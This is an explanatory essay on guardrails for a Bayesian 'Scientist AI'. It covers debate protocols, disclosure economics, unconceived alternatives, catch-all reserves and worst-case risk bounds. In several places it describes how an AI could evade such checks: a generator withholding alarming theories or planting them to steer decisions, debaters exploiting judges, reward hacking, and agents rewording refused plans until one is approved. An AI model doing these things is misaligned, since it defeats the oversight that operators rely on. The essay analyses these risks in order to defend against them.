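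Other protocols let an opponent challenge a number instead of proposing a theory. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies debate with cross-examination, in which a prover states the probability of each next step in a calculation. The cross-examiner either accepts the probability or stops the debate so that the verifier can check that one number. This would help when a scorer misjudges a listed theory, but not when the generator omits a theory, because an omitted theory has no stated probability to challenge.

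### When nobody can find the gap

An opponent may know that something is missing without being able to say what. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest prover claims that the number has no factors. It divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor.

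Both players can quickly check that the number isn't prime, so they know at least one interval contains a factor. But finding the right interval means factoring the number, and no known method does that quickly on an ordinary computer. The opponent loses the debate even though it is right. Beth Barnes described this weakness, called the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020.

A claim that a list of theories is complete has much the same structure. The generator could break it into claims that no good theory involves the pipes, none involves the pumps, and so on for every part of the reactor. If all the listed theories fit the data badly, both players may know that at least one of these claims is false without knowing which.

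Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the opponent's job. The prover still splits its claim into subclaims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover gets the direction right, its reward grows with the size of the error. The next round splits the chosen subclaim in the same way, and in the last round human judgement replaces the estimate.

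Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only ten points, so it can't earn much. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The estimator no longer loses just because it can't locate the flaw.

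### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee has two parts. Let d be the number of times the argument splits, and let ρ measure how sensitive its conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. An honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, some estimator with moderately more computation can keep the average payoff to at most:

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η

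Here η is a small error that more computation can reduce. A prover that lies more often therefore earns less. A second theorem applies when the prover has found its best strategy against an estimator that responds well. The prover then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. If ρ is 2, d is 3 and ε is 0.01, this fraction is over 95%, provided the theorem's conditions hold for at least 99.94% of the questions.

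Those conditions are a problem for lists of theories. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its argument, and each question must have a proof that humans can check, whether the answer is yes or no. A missing theory proves that a list is incomplete, but we know of nothing comparable that proves an open-ended list complete.

The remaining condition, stability, requires ρ to be small. If every subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a ρ% chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

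The claim "Nothing is missing from any of these ten classes" is much more fragile, because a single error makes it false. Suppose exactly one of the ten subclaims is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Then each subclaim has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong. So ρ is 10, the highest value possible for ten subclaims.

Three rounds of splitting into ten would divide the space of theories into 1,000 classes, and an honest prover's guaranteed payoff would fall to 1/10,000. The estimator's computation also grows by a factor of eight for each additional subclaim per round, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. Splitting into two each time avoids that growth, but it takes ten rounds to reach 1,024 classes, and the guaranteed payoff is still only 1/2,048.

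When stability fails, the protocol errs towards rejecting the prover's argument, which is the better error for a guardrail. In the cases the theorem covers, it might reject a correct claim that a list is complete, but on average it wouldn't reward a prover for presenting an incomplete list as complete.

A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected a mistake in the main theorem caused by defining stability with the wrong kind of probability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the corrected condition further. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their protocol lacks the Bayesian structure of the Scientist AI and hope later work will combine the two.

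### Experiments with debate

In the experiments closest to finding an omission, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Debate often helped, because each debater could quote what the other had left out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the text too, and takes this as a sign that some of the gain came from revealing evidence rather than from better checking. That is encouraging for missing theories, which also have to be revealed, but those debaters had the missing evidence in front of them, whereas an opponent at the reactor has to think of the blocked pipe.

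In their own experiment, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, the judge's false approvals fell by 7.3 to 10 points.

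A critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. One round of criticism gave most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and their critic always had a visible solution to examine.

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy didn't change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

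The same debates had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy. For an AI scorer, these results are less promising than the human ones. However, the judges had both statements from the start, so the experiment tested how people and models choose between known answers.

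Training may change how debaters behave. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of debate training. In one, the training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. In the other, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuade best when they argue for what they believe, although their arguments for the other side can be more elaborate and of higher quality. An opponent assigned to defend an unlikely theory might therefore make a weak case for it. A weak case matters less if a scorer evaluates the theory and ignores the rhetoric.

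None of these experiments asked an opponent to find a theory that nobody had listed. An assessor could test this by simulating data from a known theory, taking that theory off the list if the generator had found it, and counting how often the opponent named it. Running the same test with and without a reward would show whether the reward helps.

### When silence is evidence

If an opponent names no missing theory, the reader has to decide how strongly that suggests none is missing. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which an informed party can withhold information but can't lie. A generator paired with a good scorer is in roughly that position, because it can leave out a good theory but can't make a bad one look good. Bengio likewise expects that the Scientist AI as a whole may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

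Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed how sceptical buyers can force sellers to disclose quality. Suppose grain comes in qualities from 1 to 10, all equally common, and sellers know the quality of their grain and can prove it with a certificate. If buyers paid the average of 5.5 for uncertified grain, sellers with grain of 6 or above would do better to show their certificates. The average of the rest would then be 3, so sellers with 4 and 5 would also show theirs. This continues until only the worst grain goes without a certificate, so buyers can safely assume the worst about any seller without one.

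*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) considers buyers who don't reason this way. These buyers can still learn the truth if several informed parties compete and their interests conflict strongly enough, because one party gains by revealing what another withholds. This is the economic argument for having an opponent in debate.

Disclosure is incomplete when silence may mean ignorance. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Ronald Dye, 1985) analyses this for investors who can't tell whether a company's manager has any news to report. Suppose half the grain sellers have never had their grain tested. Buyers then pay about 4.6 for uncertified grain, since much of it is good. Sellers who know their grain is between 1 and 4 stay silent and sell it at that price, while those with 5 or above still show their certificates.

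A generator's silence is ambiguous in the same way, because the generator may not have found the rival theory. Unlike a seller with excellent grain, who can prove its quality, a generator that has searched thoroughly and found nothing can't prove that no rival exists. A manager who assumed the worst about every silence would never run the reactor at full load. Scepticism also can't make a generator report a theory it hasn't found, and it affects what the generator does report only if its reward in training depends on how people respond to its silence.

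We can still calculate what silence is worth. Suppose a strong rival theory exists with probability 0.5, and a generator finds it 60% of the time if it exists. If the generator reports everything it finds, it will be silent in two cases. Either the rival exists and the generator missed it, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or there is no rival, with probability 0.5. After silence, the probability that a rival exists is:

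0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29

If the generator always hides the rival, it proposes no rival whether or not one exists, so the probability stays at 0.5. The table also includes intermediate cases, such as two generators that each find the rival 60% of the time.

| Who has searched | Chance that an existing rival goes unreported | Probability of a rival after silence |
|---|---|---|
| One generator that always hides the rival | 100% | 0.50 |
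| One generator that hides it half the time | 70% | 0.41 |
| One generator that reports all it finds | 40% | 0.29 |
| Two that report all they find, sharing a blind spot worth 30 of the 40 points | 31% | 0.24 |
| Two that report all they find, with independent misses | 16% | 0.14 |

Even if the generator hid every alarming theory, an opponent rewarded for naming such theories could bring the probability down to 0.29, as long as it also finds the rival 60% of the time. That rate has to be measured in tests with planted theories. The tests should use the same rewards as normal operation, because a system that reports a rival in a neutral test might leave it out when approval is at stake.

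## Making decisions when the list may be incomplete

More proposers and a good opponent make it less likely that the list is missing a theory, but they can't rule it out. The reactor's manager still has to decide whether to run the plant. Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar question, whether scientists should believe the best theory on their list.

### The best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen objected to inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting whichever theory best explains the evidence. Scientists can choose only among explanations they have thought of, so if all of those are false, the one they accept is only the best of a bad lot. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, points out that the inference needs an extra premise, namely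 that no explanation scientists failed to think of is as good as the best one they have.

Kyle Stanford (2006) drew a similar worry from the history of science. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their own evidence supported and that later scientists accepted, so today's scientists are probably missing some too. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. An older argument relies only on the claim that many successful theories turned out to be false. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends Stanford's version against the charge that it is a distraction, arguing that it also explains why science falls short.

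Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, splits van Fraassen's argument into two premises. The first is that scientists reliably rank the theories they have, and the second is that they have no reason to think the true theory is among them. Believing the top theory would then be like expecting a runner to win at the Olympics because he is the fastest miler in Britain.

The first premise describes a perfect scorer, and the second describes a generator that nobody has tested. A ranking is enough for some purposes, such as choosing which theory to work on next. But Lipton points out that someone deciding whether to give a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than other drugs. A guardrail also requires a probability, not just a ranking.

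### Replies to the objection

Lipton suggests accepting the best explanation only if it is also good enough. This would help when every theory on the list fits the evidence badly. It wouldn't help at the dam, where all four explanations might fit the seepage equally well.

His bolder reply is that scientists don't need a complete list, because they can compare a theory with its negation, and one of those two must be true. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén answers with the example of someone who comes home to a broken lock and missing valuables. The hypothesis that there was a break-in explains the scene, while its negation explains nothing, so the break-in hypothesis wins automatically. Almost any other explanation would also win against its own negation.

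The reactor calculation has the same difficulty. To compare "the thermometer is faulty" with "the thermometer is not faulty", the scorer needs the probability of the spikes if the thermometer works. This probability is 0.6 if a blocked pipe is the only alternative, but a scorer that was never given the blocked-pipe hypothesis cannot calculate it.

Lipton also argues that the two premises contradict each other. Scientists use theories they already accept to rank new ones, so a reliable ranking requires the accepted theories to be roughly true. But those theories were once candidates themselves, so the truth must often have been on the list. Dellsén rejects this reply as well. I think it has some force for science as a whole, but much less for a particular list. In the coin example, the system correctly ranked a bias of 0.6 above one of 0.5, although both were false. It had to recognise heads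 and tails correctly, but the true bias didn't have to be on the list.

Dellsén concludes that revising the rule of inference would be more useful than attacking the objection. Davey (2024) proposes such a revision in *There Are No Bad Lots*. People must have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before inferring anything, so inference comes late in an inquiry. A dam engineer could meet that standard for internal erosion. The standard would have been little help with Mercury's orbit, because general relativity was not easily available to anyone.

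### When nobody finds an alternative

*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves that, under certain assumptions, a long search that finds no rival to a theory supports that theory. If there are few alternatives, the search is more likely to fail, and scientists are more likely to have already found an adequate theory. "Adequate" here means consistent with all past and future observations, which is weaker than true. The proof allows for infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain that there are that many.

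A search that finds no alternatives may also mean that the problem is hard. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or several, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. The theory is adequate 90% of the time if it has no alternatives and 20% of the time if it has several. If alternatives exist, the search misses them all 10% of the time on an easy problem and 90% of the time on a hard one.

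The theory has a 55% chance of being adequate before the search and 67% if the search finds no alternatives. But finding none also raises the chance that the problem is hard from 50% to 63%, a slightly larger proportional increase. If the search missed the alternatives 90% of the time on easy problems too, the theory's chance of being adequate would rise only to 57%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also applies when a generator proposes no alternatives.

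In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, Herzberg (2014) points out that the proof assumes the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's complexity, and proves a more general version. Van Basshuysen (2015) objects in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument* that the proof can convince only people who already accept this kind of support. Tushar Menon has argued that the support is significant only for implausibly tuned priors. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that suitable priors are plausible in a successful field of research.

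The argument may also support a general idea without supporting any specific version of it. Dawid and colleagues describe how particle physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism for decades because they could find no alternative to it. Several specific models could have realised the mechanism, and the physicists had no particular confidence in any one of them.

### Probability for "something else"

In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding to the list a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has yet stated. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop this idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016).

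In the main example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. In a clean kitchen each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and in a careless one 20%. All five tests come back positive. The chance of that is 1 in 10 billion for the clean kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for the careless one. If the two theories started out equally probable, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the clean one. The inspector then wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, which would make every test positive.

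Let τ be the prior probability of the catch-all, L the average likelihood of the listed theories, weighted by their priors, and x the probability that "something else" gives to the five positive tests. Bayes' rule gives:

posterior of the catch-all = τ · x ÷ [τ · x + (1 − τ) · L]

For the inspector's two theories, L is 0.00016. But x has no definite value. "Something else" includes contaminated strips, which would always give five positives, and strips too old to react, which never would. It also includes everything between them. With τ at 5%, the result could be almost anything:

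| Chance that "something else" gives to five positive tests | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.00016 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 77% |
| 1 | 99.7% |

So the 5% set aside at the start may not be the right amount after the data arrive. Wenmackers and Romeijn don't assign numbers to τ or x. The ratios between the listed theories' probabilities don't depend on either, so the inspector can still compare the two kitchens.

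When she thinks of the contaminated strips, she takes that theory out of the catch-all, gives it a prior, and scores it on the tests she has already done. With equal priors, it is 3,125 times as probable as the careless-kitchen theory. John Earman, who called this step "shaving off", worried that each new theory would get a smaller share of what was left. Leaving τ unspecified avoids this problem, because nobody can say how much is left.

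The drawback is that every probability becomes conditional. The inspector can say how probable a careless kitchen is if the truth is on her list, but not how probable it is overall. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this and suggest that people ignore the catch-all in ordinary work and bring it back when a new theory appears. That may be reasonable for comparing theories, but a guardrail has to act even if the truth isn't on the list.

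The Scientist AI's preference for short theories removes one of the two unknowns, the catch-all's prior. A theory's prior depends on its length and not on when someone proposes it, so the catch-all gets whatever the listed theories don't use. Five theories of 100 bits each use only about 4 × 10⁻³⁰, which leaves nearly all the prior probability for the catch-all. The catch-all's likelihood is then well defined as an average over all the unlisted theories, but calculating that average requires knowing what those theories are.

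Adding theories later also has a drawback. Normally, a Bayesian's predictions are guaranteed to eventually match those of the true theory if that theory is on the list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the 2016 proposal loses this guarantee, because false theories could be added endlessly, each tailored to the data so far. One fix is to give a new theory no credit for predicting data collected before it was proposed. This restores a version of the guarantee, but the inspector would then have to test more dishes before she could favour the theory that the strips are contaminated.

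### Turning the reserve into a decision

A decision needs a number for the catch-all after the data, even if it is only a cautious guess. Call this number the reserve, c. If the proposed theories give an average prediction of p_S, and nothing is known about what the missing theories predict, the full answer lies between:

(1 − c) · p_S and (1 − c) · p_S + c

These limits come from the omission calculations, with the reserve replacing the unknown omitted mass. For the dam estimate of 0.014 and a reserve of 0.05, the range is 0.014 to 0.064. The guardrail's threshold of 0.05 falls within that range, so the calculation doesn't settle whether the plan is safe enough.

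A cautious guardrail would approve an action only if the upper end is within the threshold. The table gives the upper end for three estimates:

| Estimate from the proposed theories | Reserve of 1% | Reserve of 3% | Reserve of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 1.4% | 2.4% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| 4% | 4.96% | 6.9% | 8.8% |

Every action in the last column exceeds the 5% threshold. The upper end can never be lower than the reserve, so a reserve above the threshold blocks every action, and a reserve equal to the threshold blocks every action with any estimated risk. A fixed reserve of 1% would make the system useless at a threshold of one in a million, so the reserve has to vary from one query to another.

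The range is also reliable only if the reserve is accurate. In the dam example, the omitted theories held 30% of the posterior, and the full answer of 0.16 lies far outside the range of 0.014 to 0.064.

### What could set the reserve

Tests with planted theories are the most direct way to estimate how much probability to reserve for theories missing from the list. If a generator missed 2% of planted theories for a certain kind of machine, a reserve somewhat above 2% would be a sensible start for similar machines. But the miss rate is an average over simulated cases, and the case at hand may be unusual.

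Poor fit is one sign that the list is incomplete. In the inspector's example, the better of her two theories gave her results a chance of about 1 in 3,000, which was a good reason to suspect a third. A low probability isn't enough by itself, because any particular long series of results is improbable. The assessor has to check whether the results are surprising compared with what the theory usually produces. Good fit doesn't justify a small reserve, because a missing theory may fit just as well and differ only in the harm it predicts.

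The reserve should also be larger when generators trained on different text produce very different lists, or when the proposed action goes beyond past experience. For example, raising the water behind a dam to a level it has reached many times is less likely to trigger an unlisted mechanism than raising it to a new height.

An assessor who knows something about the missing theories' predictions can narrow the range instead. If the missing theories gave at most a 50% chance of a leak on average, the upper end for the dam with a 5% reserve would drop from 6.4% to 3.9%, and the guardrail would approve the plan. Assuming such a limit may be justified for a well-studied machine whose unexplained faults have rarely caused accidents, but it is much harder to justify for a new kind of AI system, which has no such record.

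Whoever sets the reserve can largely decide which actions go ahead, so the generator shouldn't set the reserve for its own lists. If developers rewarded it for approvals, it could learn to report that its lists were nearly complete.

### Taking the worst plausible theory

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed a more cautious use of the list, which is to take the highest probability of harm under any theory on it. If the theories all fit the data equally well and one of them is correct, the true probability of harm can't exceed this maximum. An average could be too low, because it gives the correct theory no more weight than the others.

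Real theories aren't equally plausible, so a decision-maker has to choose how far down the list to look. Their simplest rule multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. At the reactor, the products are 0.004 for the faulty thermometer and 0.18 for the blocked pipe, so the rule uses the blocked-pipe theory's 30% chance of harm, compared with 18.4% from averaging. They prove that, after enough data, this prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem requires independent observations from an unchanging source, and it doesn't specify how much data is enough.

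For other data, the argument starts from a lower bound on the true theory's posterior. Misleading data may reduce the posterior, but with probability at least 1 − δ it never falls below δ times the theory's prior. This is because the inverse of the posterior doesn't rise on average, like the price of a stock on which nobody can expect a profit. If the price could multiply by twenty more than 5% of the time, an investor could expect to make money by buying the stock and selling it when that happened.

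Dividing the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior gives an upper bound, but it is often useless. For example, if the blocked pipe is the true theory, its prior is 0.2, and δ is 0.05, the bound at the reactor is 0.18 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2) = 18, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

The stronger bound uses a set of plausible theories. The system sorts the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, counting that theory and all the more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

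true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm predicted by any theory in the set

This holds at every step and for every action, since under these conditions the true theory always stays in the set. It also offers some protection against tampering. The two theories described earlier differ only in whether a harm signal means harm or a record of harm. With a small enough α, both will very likely stay in the set until the recording first fails, so a system could refuse the first act of tampering if that act is harmful under the true theory.

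Choosing α is difficult because nobody knows the true theory's prior. If that theory takes 100 bits to write, its prior is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With δ at 0.05, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³², and the set could then include almost any frightening theory that the data hadn't clearly contradicted.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in the simulation with the hidden string of ten zeros and ones. The agent had up to 25 turns, but the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a limit. With α close to zero, the worst-case guardrail rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little reward. With α close to one, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. At middling values of α, the guardrail did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

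So the experiment doesn't show that taking the worst plausible theory is better than averaging. It also doesn't test omissions, because the agent's list contained all 1,024 possible strings.

### How proposals change the worst case

Suppose a lift has shuddered twice. The generator might propose a worn guide rail, a fraying cable or a fault in the power supply. The products of prior and likelihood for these theories are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.15, and the chances of an accident if each is true are 1%, 90% and 1%. The table compares averaging with two worst-case rules. One keeps every theory whose product is at least a fixed standard of 0.005, and the other uses the running total with α at 0.05.

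| Theories on the list | Average | Worst case, fixed standard | Worst case, relative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide rail | 1.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Guide rail, cable | 9.1% | 90% | 90% |
| Guide rail, cable, power supply | 4.4% | 90% | 1% |
| Guide rail stated twice, cable | 5.2% | 90% | 1% |

Under the fixed standard, adding a theory can raise the worst case but never lower it. Omitting one has the reverse effect, and omitting the cable removes the warning entirely. To get approval, a generator would therefore have to withhold every plausible theory that predicts serious harm, since adding harmless ones would not help.

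Under the relative standard, adding a theory can also remove the warning. The power-supply theory reduces the cable's share of the posterior from 9.1% to 3.8%, below the 5% cutoff. If the power supply is a good explanation, the cable is less likely to be the cause, but a 3.8% chance of a 90% risk is still serious. Listing the guide-rail theory twice has almost the same effect without adding a new explanation. A smaller α would keep the cable in the set in both cases, and merging duplicates would keep it there when a theory is listed twice.

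With a fixed standard, eventually no theory would reach 0.005, because likelihoods shrink as data accumulate. The designers could instead compare each theory with a reference theory chosen in advance, so that new proposals wouldn't change the standard.

Taking the worst case also weakens the argument that an untrusted generator can do little harm by proposing bad theories. An unlikely theory gets little weight in an average, but when only the worst case counts, it can block an action by itself as soon as it is considered plausible. The catch-all can't be on the list, because "something else" might make harm certain, and the guardrail would then block every action.

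### Assuming that the truth is in the class

These bounds depend on the earlier assumption that the class of theories contains the true one. Statisticians call this assumption realisability, and the July 2026 design depends on a similar one.

This answers van Fraassen fairly well for the whole class, since a class that includes programs of any length is hardly a bad lot. But the generator's list can still be a bad lot. The 2024 bound takes the maximum over plausible theories from the whole class. If the system takes the maximum over the list instead, the proof works only if the true theory is on that list.

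Even with a complete list of hypotheses, there might not be enough evidence to identify a danger. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define safety relative to the ideal posterior, not the truth, and they say their theorems don't settle whether that posterior is enough to identify the relevant hazards. For a perfectly accurate Predictor to be safe, they need a separate condition, guardrail adequacy, which holds if deploying the ideal posterior behind its guardrail would be safe enough.

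In 2024 they suggested a possible way to relax the assumption that the class contains one model that is right about the whole world, but left it as an open problem. People often judge a risky decision by explaining only what could go wrong, without a theory of everything else. Bounds that used such partial explanations might not need the assumption.

### What refusing costs

When the estimated risk is too high, the 2026 system returns "noprediction" instead of an answer, which can trigger a fallback chosen in advance. Withholding the answer is safe only if the fallback is safe. Shutting down a reactor may be nearly harmless, but delaying a medical treatment may seriously harm the patient.

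A threshold of 5% makes sense if the accident would be 20 times as bad as a needless refusal. If the harm of refusing is set at 1, the dam's range of 1.4% to 6.4% puts the expected harm of approving between 0.27 and 1.27. Someone who wants to limit the worst expected harm would refuse, but someone who wants to limit regret would approve, because approving can turn out at most 0.27 worse than refusing, while refusing can turn out 0.73 worse than approving. The calculation doesn't determine which aim is right.

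If the upper end is over the threshold only because of the reserve, the operator can often do better than either option by paying for another search, asking an engineer, or checking the colour of the seepage.

Frequent refusals also wear down the people who receive them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a guardrail refuses all the dangerous requests and 5% of the safe ones. About 98% of its refusals will be mistaken. Operators may well start overriding refusals out of habit, or persuade the designers to shrink the reserve.

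Other people could exploit the refusals. A competitor who wanted to stop a project could publish an alarming theory just plausible enough for the guardrail to include it in the worst case. A generator with a goal could propose such theories only about actions that conflict with that goal, steering decisions through the guardrail without getting anything dangerous approved. If refused requests go to a system with weaker checks, an attacker could also provoke a refusal to get a request sent there.

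An agent whose plans keep being refused could reword them and try again. If each new version had an independent 2% chance of being approved, the chance of at least one approval in 50 attempts would be about 64%. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem that an agent may learn loopholes in the risk estimate, and the 2026 paper leaves adversarial queries outside its scope. Designers could limit retries and treat reworded versions as one request. They could also require the generator to support both blocking and approving an action with reasons that an independent reviewer can check.
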